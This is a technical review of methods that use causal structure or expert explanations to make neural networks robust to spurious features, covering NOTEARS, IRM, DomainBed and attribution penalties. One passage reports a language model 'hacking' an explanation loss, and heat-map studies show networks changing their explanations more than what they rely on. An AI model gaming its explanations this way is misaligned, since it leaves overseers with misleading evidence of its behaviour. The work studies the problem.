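CASTLE takes its graph penalty from NOTEARS, a method that Zheng and colleagues published in 2018. NOTEARS had done remarkably well at recovering graphs from simulated data, and Reisach and colleagues found out why. Suppose that $A$ causes $B$, with $B=A+N$, and that $A$ and the noise $N$ each have variance 1. The method adds up the squared errors that remain once each variable is predicted from its parents:

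| Units | Error for $A\to B$ | Error for $B\to A$ | Preferred arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | $A\to B$ (correct) |
| $A$ in units ten times smaller | 100 + 1 = 101 | 2 + 50 = 52 | $B\to A$ (wrong) |
| Both rescaled to variance 1 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | Neither |

The squared error favours arrows from variables with low variance to variables with high variance. In typical simulations, each effect adds its own noise to the variation from its causes, so variance tends to grow along the arrows and the favoured direction is the correct one. Reisach and colleagues found that the order of the variances agreed with the causal order for more than 94% of the causal paths in their simulations, but for only 57% in a real protein dataset, where chance would give 50%. A crude method that sorted the variables by variance and then ran regressions matched NOTEARS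 on the simulated data. When they rescaled every variable to the same variance, NOTEARS did far worse.

Kaiser and Sipos (2021), in *Unsuitability of NOTEARS for Causal Graph Discovery*, also independently found that rescaling could greatly change the graph, and judged the method unsuitable for finding causal relations. Seng, Zečević and colleagues (2022), in *Tearing Apart NOTEARS*, showed that they could control which graph it returned by changing even only some of the variances. *Sortability of Time Series Data* (2024) cautions that discarding scale could be premature because it may sometimes carry real causal information. But a researcher would need some reason to trust the scale. Reisach and colleagues give the example of darts, where a player's distance from the board affects how far the dart lands from its target. Both are measured in centimetres, yet the effect may well vary less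 than the cause.

Kyono and colleagues rescaled all continuous variables to a variance of 1, which removes the differences in variance that NOTEARS exploits. CASTLE's loss is still biased, because it counts the target's error twice, once for prediction and once for reconstruction. If a single feature explains half of the target's variance, with $\lambda=1$ and no sparsity term, an arrow from the feature to the target gives a loss of 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, and the reverse arrow gives 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. In this simple case CASTLE draws the arrow towards the target even if the target causes the feature, as an infection causes a fever.

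### Penalising the features that a graph search rejects

Bhasker, Kolbinger and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-CaRe*, separate the graph search from the training of the predictor. They first run Fast Causal Inference, a search based on independence tests that allows for hidden variables. It marks a feature as acceptable if the graph has a line between the feature and the target with an arrowhead at the target. Training then adds a penalty on the attributions of all the other features:

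$$\Omega=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left|x_{ij}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}}\right|(1-A_j)$$

Here $A_j$ is 1 for an acceptable feature and 0 for any other, and the term between the bars is gradient-times-input.

The marking rule accepts features that merely share a hidden cause with the target, because they improve predictions. If hospitals differ in unrecorded ways that affect the diagnosis, the rule could accept an X-ray tag, even though the tag's link to the diagnosis would change at a new hospital. The rule can also reject a real cause. If the target has only one cause and one effect in the data, independence tests can't determine the direction of either causal link, so the method penalises both features.

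Bhasker and colleagues tested the method on simulated patients with five features. Two were causes of the outcome, one was pure noise, and two, a "proxy" and a "spurious" feature, depended on the outcome. The proxy behaved the same way in training and testing, like a symptom of a disease. The spurious feature had exactly the same distribution as the proxy in training but became noise in the test data. The table shows median F1 scores, which combine the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases found:

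| Model | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Network, no penalty | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Network, weight decay and early stopping | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Network, Adaptive-CaRe | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression, accepted features only | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| CASTLE | 0.64 | 0.56 |

The penalty narrowed the gap between training and test scores by lowering the training score, without improving the test score. This has some value, since a developer who saw the plain network's training score of 0.99 would expect far too much of it. But a narrow gap is not enough, because a model that guessed at random would have no gap. The table also lacks the most useful comparison, a network trained only on the accepted features, which would show whether the penalty does better than deleting the other features.

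CASTLE's poor result is hard to interpret. In training, the proxy and the spurious feature each identify the outcome on their own in about 98% of cases, so a score of 0.64 suggests CASTLE failed to fit the data, perhaps because of its settings. Bhasker and colleagues attribute its poor test result to its assumption that there are no hidden common causes. Either way, this outside comparison doesn't reproduce the advantage Kyono and colleagues reported.

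The simulation also shows that a search for causes can discourage the use of a good predictor. The proxy alone would have been about 98% accurate on the test data too, but the method penalises it along with the spurious feature. No method could have kept the proxy and dropped the spurious feature based on the training data alone, because the two are interchangeable there.

A second test used ALARM, a standard model of patient monitoring, to simulate 100 patients and predict high blood pressure. With a strong penalty, the network relied mainly on the two true causes, cardiac output and vascular resistance, but its median F1 was only 0.56, against 0.70 for a network with weight decay and early stopping. A penalty a hundred times weaker raised the score to 0.67, but the network also used easier predictors such as heart rate. The test patients came from the same distribution as the training patients,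 so the experiment measured how much the penalty reduced predictive performance but not whether it made the network more robust. The same is true of a third test, which predicted deaths in hospital from the records of 500 real patients.

Bhasker and colleagues used SHAP, a post-hoc explanation method, to show that the penalty makes networks rely on causes. This is a better check than repeating gradient-times-input, because a network could keep that value low without ignoring a feature. If the network's output jumped sharply as the spurious feature crossed zero and was flat elsewhere, gradient-times-input would be close to zero almost everywhere, but SHAP would still detect the jump. They also used the marginal version of SHAP, which is suited to finding out what a model uses. But SHAP can also miss features that a network relies on, and in the ALARM and hospital tests it provides the only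 evidence that the network's behaviour would hold up under a shift. A more direct test of whether the network relies on the rejected features would be to replace them with values from other patients and count how many predictions change.

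## Does telling a model which features should matter make it use them?

Adaptive-CaRe penalises the attributions of features that a graph search rejects, so it can only be as good as the search. Sometimes a person already knows which features should matter. A radiologist doesn't need data from a second hospital to say that a hospital tag has nothing to do with pneumonia. Explanation regularisation adds such knowledge to training as a penalty on attributions.

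### Penalising gradients

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed an early version for neural networks. For each training case $n$, someone sets $A_{nd}=1$ if feature $d$ should not matter, and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

$$\text{cross-entropy}+\lambda_1\sum_n\sum_d\Bigl(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Bigr)^2+\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

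where $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ and the $\theta_i$ are the network's parameters. The middle term grows when a small change in a marked feature would change the predicted probabilities. Ross and colleagues chose not to reward large gradients on relevant features, because a good model can have small gradients there too when a case is far from the decision boundary.

In one test, researchers added a grey square to a corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network was right on 99.6% of the training images but only 55% of the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level of a network trained on digits without squares.

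Another test used tiny coloured images that two different rules could classify perfectly. One rule compared the four corner pixels and the other compared three pixels in the top row. Without marked images, networks always learned the corner rule, but they learned the other when the team marked the corners. Fifty marked images, 0.2% of the dataset, were enough if every training batch included some. The data alone underspecified which rule to learn, and the marks supplied the missing information.

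Held-out images have the same squares, so cross-validation doesn't help choose $\lambda_1$. Ross and colleagues recommend raising it until the penalty and the cross-entropy are about equal.

They also proposed a method for developers who don't know which features are wrong. The developer trains a network, marks the features with the largest gradients, and trains another network that must avoid them. After several rounds, an expert picks the network that relies on the most sensible features. On the digits, the second network already relied on the squares little enough to match the 96% baseline, although some later networks began to use them again.

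This search works only if the first model weights some features more heavily than others. In the two-feature example, where $y=x_1=x_2$ in all the training data, a first model with weights of 1 and 0 leads to a second with weights of 0 and 1. But if the first model has weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the method marks both features, and the next model again weights them equally.

### Matching an expert's curve

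Experts often know how a feature affects the outcome as well as whether it matters. They may know that running lowers body-mass index (BMI), or that a drug helps up to a certain dose and then does harm. In *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors*, Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues (2022) have the expert describe such an effect as a curve, and they train the network so that the effect it learns matches that curve.

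They treat the network as a causal model of its own output. If $Y$ is a person's real BMI and $\hat Y$ is the network's prediction, then $E[\hat Y\mid do(x)]$ is the average prediction when someone sets an input to $x$, while $E[Y\mid do(x)]$ is the average BMI when someone changes the real quantity to $x$. A developer can measure an input's direct effect on the prediction, since the inputs are the prediction's only direct causes. The expert has to supply the effect on real BMI.

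Effects can also be direct or total. Suppose a network predicts a BMI of 30 minus 0.1 for every mile walked per week, and that each dog a person owns adds 4 miles. One more dog has no direct effect on the prediction, because the prediction stays the same if the miles do. Its total effect is −0.4. If $t$ is the feature of interest and the $z_j$ are the features it affects, the total effect has the slope

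$$\frac{d\hat Y}{dt}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial t}+\sum_j\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j}\,\frac{dz_j}{dt}$$

The first term alone is the slope of the direct effect. For a single feature, the penalty is

$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\max\bigl\{0,\ |s_n-g'(t_n)|-\epsilon\bigr\}$$

where $s_n$ is the network's slope for case $n$, $g'$ is the slope of the expert's curve, and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance. If the expert says that a feature has no direct effect, $g'$ is zero and the penalty is much like Ross and colleagues'. For total effects, the expert must also say which features affect which, because the data alone may fit several causal graphs.

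The networks followed the curves closely and lost little accuracy. On simulated data about grape yields, the typical gap between the network's direct effect for acidity and the true one fell from 0.600 to 0.064, while accuracy fell from 82.95% to 82.60%. For the records behind the COMPAS debate, the team specified that race should have no direct effect. The measured effect of the category "African American" fell from 0.055 to 0.016, and accuracy fell from 67.9% to 67.1%. The largest drop in accuracy in the main experiments was on Boston house prices, from 88.2% to 85.3%.

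These results mostly confirm that the penalty worked as intended, because on the real datasets Kancheti and colleagues compared the networks with the same curves they had trained them to follow. Their method of measuring effects also relies on the network's gradients. As separate evidence that the networks became more robust, they added strong random noise to data on cars' fuel consumption, and accuracy was 79.7% with the penalty and 68.4% without it. But with weak noise, the ordinary network did slightly better. Random noise is also a different problem from a spurious feature whose link to the target changes, and a generic penalty that makes a network less sensitive to its inputs might help with noise just as much.

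A true statement about the world can also be a bad constraint on a model. In the brain-recording example, the second sensor picks up only the heartbeat, and the perfect model subtracts its reading from the first sensor's. The second sensor's reading has no effect on the condition, so an expert might ask for its curve to be flat. The model could then use only the first sensor. If the heartbeat has a standard deviation of 3, the best weight on that sensor falls from 1 to 0.1 and the mean squared error rises from 0 to 0.9, close to the error of 1 from always predicting 0.

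### Why a flat gradient is not enough

A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. Let $t$ be 1 if an X-ray carries hospital A's tag and 0 if it does not, and suppose a network adds $3t^2-2t^3$ to its pneumonia score. The slope of this term is $6t-6t^2$, which is zero at both 0 and 1. The gradient penalty is therefore zero on every X-ray, yet adding the tag raises the score by one point.

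*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) found the same fault in a small network with one relevant and one irrelevant feature. The network's decision boundary ran in the right direction at every training point but curved in between, so the irrelevant feature still affected predictions. A strong penalty on the size of the parameters straightened the boundary by making the whole network smoother. An approximate analysis of Gaussian-process regression, a simpler kind of model, also suggested that gradient penalties need strong smoothing. But smoothing can also weaken a network's response to relevant features.

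Their alternative is to change the marked features during training and require the right answer anyway:

$$\sum_n\Bigl[\ell\bigl(f(x_n),y_n\bigr)+\alpha\max_{|\epsilon|\le\kappa}\ell\bigl(f(x_n+\epsilon\odot m_n),y_n\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, $m_n$ marks the irrelevant features of case $n$, and $\kappa$ limits the size of the change. With $\kappa=1$, the changes include adding and removing the tag, so the network in the example would incur a penalty for its extra point. Finding the worst change exactly is usually too hard, so one version searches for it by following gradients. Another calculates intervals that are guaranteed to contain the network's outputs for all allowed changes, but it works best on small networks.

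Heo and colleagues compared the methods on several image tasks. In the first, half of each image showed a digit and the other half a simple pattern that revealed the answer during training. In the second, networks had to recognise diseased leaves without using the background, which the team replaced with a uniform colour for testing. In the third, the task was to detect skin cancer, and coloured patches appeared in about half of the images of harmless lesions. The table shows accuracy on whichever group of images each network handled worst:

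| Training | Digits | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Worst change, by search | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Worst change, by intervals | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| Search and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

Perturbation alone performed only modestly on the digits, where half the pixels were irrelevant. A simplified version that adds random noise suggests one reason, which is that the noise largely averages out across many irrelevant features. Suppose that $D$ irrelevant features all equal the target, and that one relevant feature measures it with an error variance of 0.1. Training adds independent noise with variance 1 to each irrelevant feature. The best linear model gives the relevant feature a weight of 0.91 when there is one irrelevant feature, but only 0.1 when there are 90. Combining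 perturbation with a gradient penalty largely solved the problem on the digits.

The gradient penalty's result on skin lesions varied by about 7 points between runs, so the differences there are uncertain. On the digits, the team chose its settings using validation images in which the misleading pattern no longer revealed the answer. A developer with such images could simply add them to the training data.

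The improvement on skin lesions also came with lower accuracy on the cancers themselves, which fell from 79.6% with ordinary training to 63.2% with the gradient penalty and 70.4% with the combined method. Part of this drop may reflect a better balance between missed cancers and false alarms, because the ordinary network misclassified 44% of the harmless lesions that had no patch. But a hospital might not accept missing more cancers to reduce false alarms.

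The networks also kept using the patches. When Heo and colleagues painted over the patches with an average colour, the search-based method's accuracy on those images fell from 99.0% to 62.2%. The interval-based method's accuracy fell less, from 98.5% to 81.6%, although both results varied by about 17 points between runs.

### Explanations that improve more than the model

A network can also satisfy an attribution penalty without changing what it relies on. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained a language model to judge whether film reviews were positive, and penalised it when its attributions did not match the words that human annotators had marked as explaining the label. They then checked the result with attribution methods not used in training.

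Their first penalty acted on attention in the model's top layer, the weights that layer uses to combine information from different words. Another acted on attention rollout, which combines attention weights across all layers. In a stricter version, they required the mismatch to be close to the lowest they could achieve. The first three numeric columns show how well each method's scores separated the marked words from the rest, where 50 is chance. ALTI and DecompX trace information through the whole model. The last two columns show classification scores (F1) on reviews from other sources.

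| Training | Top-layer attention | ALTI | DecompX | Longer film reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.6 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 91.0 | 94.4 |
| Penalty on top-layer attention | 78.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 93.1 | 95.1 |
| Strict penalty on rollout | 63.2 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 89.6 | 92.4 |

The first penalty greatly changed the attention scores but hardly affected the other methods. Lower layers mix the words together before the information reaches the top layer. The top layer can therefore put all its attention on "brilliant" even though the information stored at that position comes partly from the director's name. Ferreira and colleagues describe this as the model "hacking" the explanation loss.

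The strict penalty on rollout did change the other methods' scores, which suggests that the model relied more on the marked words. But the model did worse on reviews from new sources. Greater reliance on those words therefore doesn't explain the small gains from the first penalty, which came largely from having fewer bad training runs. Across runs, agreement with the human annotations also did not predict accuracy on new sources.

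Ferreira and colleagues studied only one pretrained model and one task, but other work on text has also had mixed results. According to *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025), Bhan and colleagues found that guiding models with human-marked words did not necessarily help in a new domain, and Kozlova and colleagues mostly found no benefit from eye-tracking data.

With text, nobody knows for certain which words the model uses. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) avoided this problem by adding the shortcuts themselves. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and made one of three cues predict the type of clothing: a coloured square in a corner, the kind of background, or a tint over the whole image. They could then test the networks on images where the cue was random, and on images that contained only the clothing or only the cue.

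Penalties on attributions increased the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy with random cues by at most 1.6 points. Training on extra copies of the images showing only the clothing raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the team chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on the same kind of test images. The penalties acted on gradient maps, and the improvement in attributions carried over well to related methods such as integrated gradients but less reliably to LIME and SHAP.

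In one setting, the corner square matched the clothing 95% of the time and the team used all its training methods together. The network became more accurate when the squares were random, relied less on the square, and produced heat maps that concentrated on the clothing. But the maps became less faithful, judged by whether changing the highest-scoring pixels affected the prediction most. Dembinsky and colleagues conclude that training had changed the explanations more than the network.

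They connect this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. A heat map that highlights the lungs is some evidence that an ordinary network uses them. It is much weaker evidence if the developer trained the network to produce such maps, because the network might have learned to do so while still using the tag. The developer needs a test that training did not target, such as swapping the tags. Even perturbation training needs such a test, as the painted-over patches showed.

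### When the expert is wrong

All these methods enforce an expert's mistakes as readily as correct knowledge, and accuracy is a poor guide to whether the expert was right. Kancheti and colleagues generated data in which the true slope of an effect was 2, then trained networks to follow slopes between 1 and 3. Accuracy was highest at 2 but ranged only from 86.35% to 87.60%, and a network without the penalty scored 87.00%. Larger errors can be easier to notice. On medical-spending data where they expected race to have no direct effect, imposing a slope of 3 lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 83.4%.

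Correct guidance from an expert can also lower a model's accuracy. Ross and colleagues recall a model from Caruana and colleagues that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as lower risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the patients with asthma in the records had done well because the hospital gave them better care. An expert who required asthma to raise the predicted risk would make the model safer for deciding who needs care, but would lower its accuracy on held-out data from the same hospital.

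### Pixels and words

An expert can say how age or blood pressure should affect a prediction, but a single pixel has no fixed meaning. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that irrelevant features may be hard to specify when they are pixels or the components of word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words. In practice, people mark a region of an image, which specifies the pixels the network should use but not what it should detect in them. In Dembinsky and colleagues' experiment, methods that relied on the outline of the clothing helped less against the tint, because the tint also covered the clothing.

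Chest X-rays have the same problem. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, trained networks to detect pneumonia on films taken from two directions, front to back and back to front. In training, 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one direction, and in testing they came mostly from the other. Boxes on the films marked the signs of pneumonia. The table shows each network's AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, and the overlap between its gradient maps and the boxes:

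| Training | AUROC | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask, another gradient penalty | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Matching internal activity | 0.68 | 0.08 |

The last method shuffled the pixels outside the boxes in a copy of each film, then penalised differences between the network's internal activity on the copy and on the full film. It gave the best predictions and the worst overlap. But when the direction was unrelated to the diagnosis in training, it lowered the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.60.

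Ross and colleagues' penalty may have had so little effect partly because of its form. It applies to the gradient of the summed log-probabilities, which with two classes is proportional to $1-2p$, where $p$ is the probability of pneumonia. The penalty is therefore zero when $p$ is one half, where a small change can reverse the diagnosis.

Viviano and colleagues also point out that misleading features can lie inside the marked region. Masking the edges of a film can hide a hospital's tag, but if the hospital's machine gives every film slightly higher contrast, the lung area still reveals which hospital the film came from.

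Highlighted words can also mislead by leaving out context. If a reviewer calls a film "not funny", highlighting only "funny" would point to the wrong answer. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025) recommends that people who select passages from medical reports include enough information to support the diagnosis and leave out irrelevant words. Models in that study learned to look for passages like the selected ones only when their training also included the full reports.

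## Do causal methods beat ordinary training and other remedies in practice?

A method that tests sets of features for stability can't work on pixels, because no single pixel causes a diagnosis. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) instead proposed letting the network learn its own features from the pixels, with a penalty that favours features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment.

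### Invariant risk minimisation

Suppose that most cows in a set of photographs stand on grass and most camels stand on sand. A network can then learn to call any green landscape a cow. If 80% of the cows stand on grass in one country's photographs and 90% in another's, the link between grass and cows varies, while the animal's shape indicates a cow in both. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation $\Phi$, a set of learned features, on which one classifier $w$ is the best possible in every environment:

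$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{such that } w \text{ minimises } R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi) \text{ over all } \bar w, \text{ for every } e$$

Here $R_e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. This problem is very hard to solve because each condition contains an optimisation of its own. In practice, Arjovsky and colleagues multiply the whole model's output by a number $w$ and ask whether changing $w$ from 1 would reduce the loss in any environment:

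$$\min_f\sum_e\left[R_e(f)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R_e(w f)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right]$$

In the earlier example, $X_1$ is a cause of the target, $X_2$ is an effect, and $X_2$ has an extra shift with variance $a$. With weights $1-b$ on $X_1$ and $b$ on $X_2$, the derivative is $-2b(1-2b-ab)$. It is zero at $b=0$ in both environments, and also at $b=\tfrac12$ in the first, where $a=0$, and at $b=\tfrac13$ in the second, where $a=1$. Only the causal weights, 1 and 0, therefore have no penalty in both environments.

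The best-known test of IRM uses coloured images of handwritten digits. The label indicates whether the digit is below 5, but the researchers flipped it in 25% of cases, so no model that uses only shape can be right more than 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green. Colour matched the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment.

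| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM performed nearly as well as the network that never saw the colours. Ordinary training fails here because it optimises for fit to the training data, and colour predicts the training labels better than shape does. IRM succeeded by accepting a worse fit.

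### How the penalty can fail

The practical penalty is weaker than the original condition, because it checks only whether multiplying the predictions by a single number would improve them. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) studies a version of the digit task with two binary features and finds that the penalty can miss the stable predictor. In one example, shape matches the label in 90% of cases in both training environments, while colour matches it in 80% of cases in one and 75% in the other.

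With labels of 1 and −1 and squared error, it is possible to work out what each method learns in this example. The outputs in the table are in the direction that the shape indicates:

| Model | Output if shape and colour agree | Output if they disagree | Training error | Error if colour matches 10% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
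| Practical IRM, strong penalty | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.76 |

The IRM solution has no penalty in either environment and fits the training data better than the shape-only model, so training selects it. But it relies more on colour than the ordinary model does, and has a larger error when the link between colour and label reverses.

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed data in which some features have a fixed relation to the label and others have one that varies by environment. They proved that, for linear models, IRM even with its original condition finds the best stable predictor only if there are more training environments than environment-dependent features.

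Suppose an X-ray has two features, contrast and tag brightness. Each equals the label (1 or −1) times a number that depends on the hospital, plus noise with variance 1. The numbers are 1 and 3 at the first hospital, and 3 and 1 at the second. Neither feature has a stable relation to the label, but their sum equals 4 times the label plus the same amount of noise at both hospitals, so IRM accepts the sum as stable. At a third hospital where both numbers are −1, the sum points to the wrong label. Data from this third hospital would have shown that the sum is unstable, but real images may have far more features whose relation to the label varies by hospital than a developer has hospitals.

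For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that uses only the stable features near the training data and behaves like an ordinary model elsewhere. Its penalty is tiny, so it scores almost the same on the training objective as the best stable predictor. But it is almost always wrong in a sufficiently different environment where the unstable features' relation to the label reverses. They proved that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. They also extended their results to similar penalties, such as risk extrapolation (REx), which penalises differences in average loss between environments.

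### The comparison with ordinary training

Two of IRM's four inventors, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, found in a large comparison that it did not beat ordinary training. Their paper, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), introduced DomainBed, a set of seven image datasets with several environments each. They trained 45,900 networks with nine methods, always holding back one environment for testing. When they chose settings using held-out data from the training environments, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy and IRM 66.0%. The best method, CORAL, which makes the features' means and covariances similar across environments, averaged 67.2%.

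The result for coloured digits depended on how the researchers chose the settings:

| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment held out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Cases from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM had a clear advantage only when its settings were chosen using the test environment, which a developer would not normally have. In the original training environments, a model that follows colour is right 85% of the time on average, compared with 75% for one that follows shape, so choosing settings by accuracy in those environments favours a weak penalty. On the other six datasets, IRM scored 1.8 points lower on average than ordinary training, even with settings chosen using the test environment.

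Those six datasets may contain little for IRM to correct. In one, the environments are photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that, outside the coloured digits, the environment changes the images but probably not the relation between image and label. Ahuja and colleagues' theory predicts that ordinary training and IRM reach the same solution in that case, given enough data. Arjovsky and colleagues had also suggested that ordinary training should often work well when people label images by looking at them, because people judge an image in much the same way everywhere.

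DomainBed therefore shows that IRM is a poor default for image classification, but only one of its datasets has the kind of shift IRM was designed for. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves questioned whether the datasets were realistic, since someone who wanted to classify cartoons could label a few and train on them. They suggested medical images from different hospitals as a better test.

Later results on more realistic data are similar. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) finds that most methods, including IRM, perform about as well as ordinary training on the *WILDS* datasets, although its own causally motivated method does better on almost all of them. Averages can also hide a benefit in the hardest environment. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that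 its method, which enforces independences implied by a causal graph, was only competitive on average but had the best accuracy in the worst environment, which is what a method built for robustness ought to improve.

### Matching the penalty to the causal structure

A causal penalty can also fail because it enforces the wrong kind of stability. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from a common test of text classifiers, which changes a detail that should not matter and checks whether the prediction changes. Let $Z$ be that detail, such as the sentiment of a product review, and let $X(z)$ be the text that the reviewer would have written if $Z$ had been $z$. A predictor is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

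$$f(X(z))=f(X(z'))\quad\text{for all } z \text{ and } z'$$

Nobody can observe both versions of a review, so Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that such a predictor must meet on ordinary data. The conditions depend on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text:

- **The text causes the label.** Readers decide whether a review is helpful by reading it. If a hidden common cause links sentiment and helpfulness, the predictions must have the same distribution for positive and negative reviews. The marginal penalty measures the difference between these two distributions.
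- **The label causes the text.** The kind of product affects what a reviewer writes. The predictions must then have the same distribution for positive and negative reviews of the same kind of product. The conditional penalty makes this comparison separately for each label.

Suppose the task is to tell reviews of clothing from reviews of other products, and that 70% of the negative reviews but only 30% of the positive ones are about clothing. A perfect classifier would label 70% of negative and 30% of positive reviews as clothing. The marginal penalty would be above zero because of this difference, but the conditional penalty would be zero.

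Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties by fine-tuning BERT on Amazon reviews. In one experiment, they altered the words "the" and "a" so that their form predicted the review's score. Switching the form changed 1.4% of predictions with the conditional penalty, which suits this task, and at least 2.8% with the marginal one. In another experiment, they swapped positive and negative adjectives. When the label caused the text, the marginal penalty made a classifier more sensitive to sentiment. The penalty that suited the task also gave better accuracy when the link between sentiment and the label changed, though it was slightly less accurate on familiar data.

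Unlike IRM, this method needs only one environment, but the developer must record $Z$ and know the causal direction. A predictor can also meet the observable condition without being counterfactually invariant. The main experiments compare the two penalties only with each other and with no penalty. A developer who has recorded $Z$ could instead reweight the training data so that $Z$ no longer predicts the label, and it is unclear whether the penalties would do better.

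Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to learn the right condition from the data. Their method considers three, where $E$ is the environment:

- The features are independent of $E$ among cases with the same label.
- The label is independent of $E$ among cases with the same features, which is close to IRM's condition.
- The features are independent of $E$ overall.

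During training, the method measures how far the network violates each condition and gives most weight to the condition that the network can satisfy while still predicting well. It assumes that one of three causal structures generated the data and that the environments differ enough to reveal which one. Behnam and Wang report the best accuracy so far on three of the DomainBed datasets. All three are among the six in which the environment probably doesn't affect how images relate to labels, so higher accuracy there is weak evidence that the method avoids spurious features.

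### Causal features against all features

When data come as tables of named features, researchers can test the idea behind these methods more directly by training one model on the features that cause the outcome and another on all the features. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, did this for 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task had a natural shift between environments, such as between racial groups in the diabetes task.

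They consulted published research, government sources and a medical practitioner to classify the features. A feature counted as causal only if it almost certainly affected the target and the reverse was hard to argue. For diabetes, these were education, former smoking, sex and marital status. A wider "arguably causal" set added features that might be causes or might influence the target in both directions, such as obesity and exercise. Features that diabetes affects, such as high blood pressure, counted as anti-causal. The causal sets were often very small:

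| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of model on each set, including boosted trees and neural networks, and tuned them on data from the training environments. In all 16 tasks, the best model with all the features was more accurate than the best causal model in both training and new environments. Its accuracy also fell no more than the causal model's from training to new environments. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in new environments. IRM and REx, which they could test on only eight tasks, typically did about as well as standard models trained on the causal or arguably causal features.

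Nastl and Hardt point out that this is consistent with the theory. In theory, the causal model has the smallest worst-case error if the data include every causal parent and the shifts can be arbitrarily large. Five features can hardly include every cause of death in hospital, and the natural shifts may have been mild. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, as in the example with $X_1$ and $X_2$, causal features are best only after a strong shift. They conclude that advocates of causal methods should provide real datasets on which those methods succeed.

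*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) objects that Nastl and Hardt did not check whether each feature's relation to the target was stable before including it. Several causal features had unstable relations to the target, while some non-causal features had stable ones that helped the full models. According to this paper, the results show that the assumptions behind causal generalisation did not hold, not that causal predictors generalise badly. Nastl and Hardt interpret their results similarly. The objection also doesn't help a developer who has data from only one environment, because she can't check which relations are stable.

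Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2026), in *When Shifts Happen*, attribute the pattern to hidden confounders whose distribution changes between environments. Suppose that a household's spending is $Y=X+U$, where $X$ is its income and $U$ its unrecorded wealth. Wealth has variance 1 and is unrelated to income. The average house price in the neighbourhood, $P$, equals $U$ plus noise with variance 0.25, and has no effect on spending. On a scale where average wealth is 0 in the training region and 2 in a new one, the errors are:

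| Model | Error in the training region | Error in the new region |
|---|---|---|
| Income only (the recorded cause) | 1 | 5 |
| Income and house price | 0.2 | 0.36 |

The non-causal feature makes the model more robust because it carries information about a missing cause. This works only as long as house prices keep reflecting wealth in the same way.

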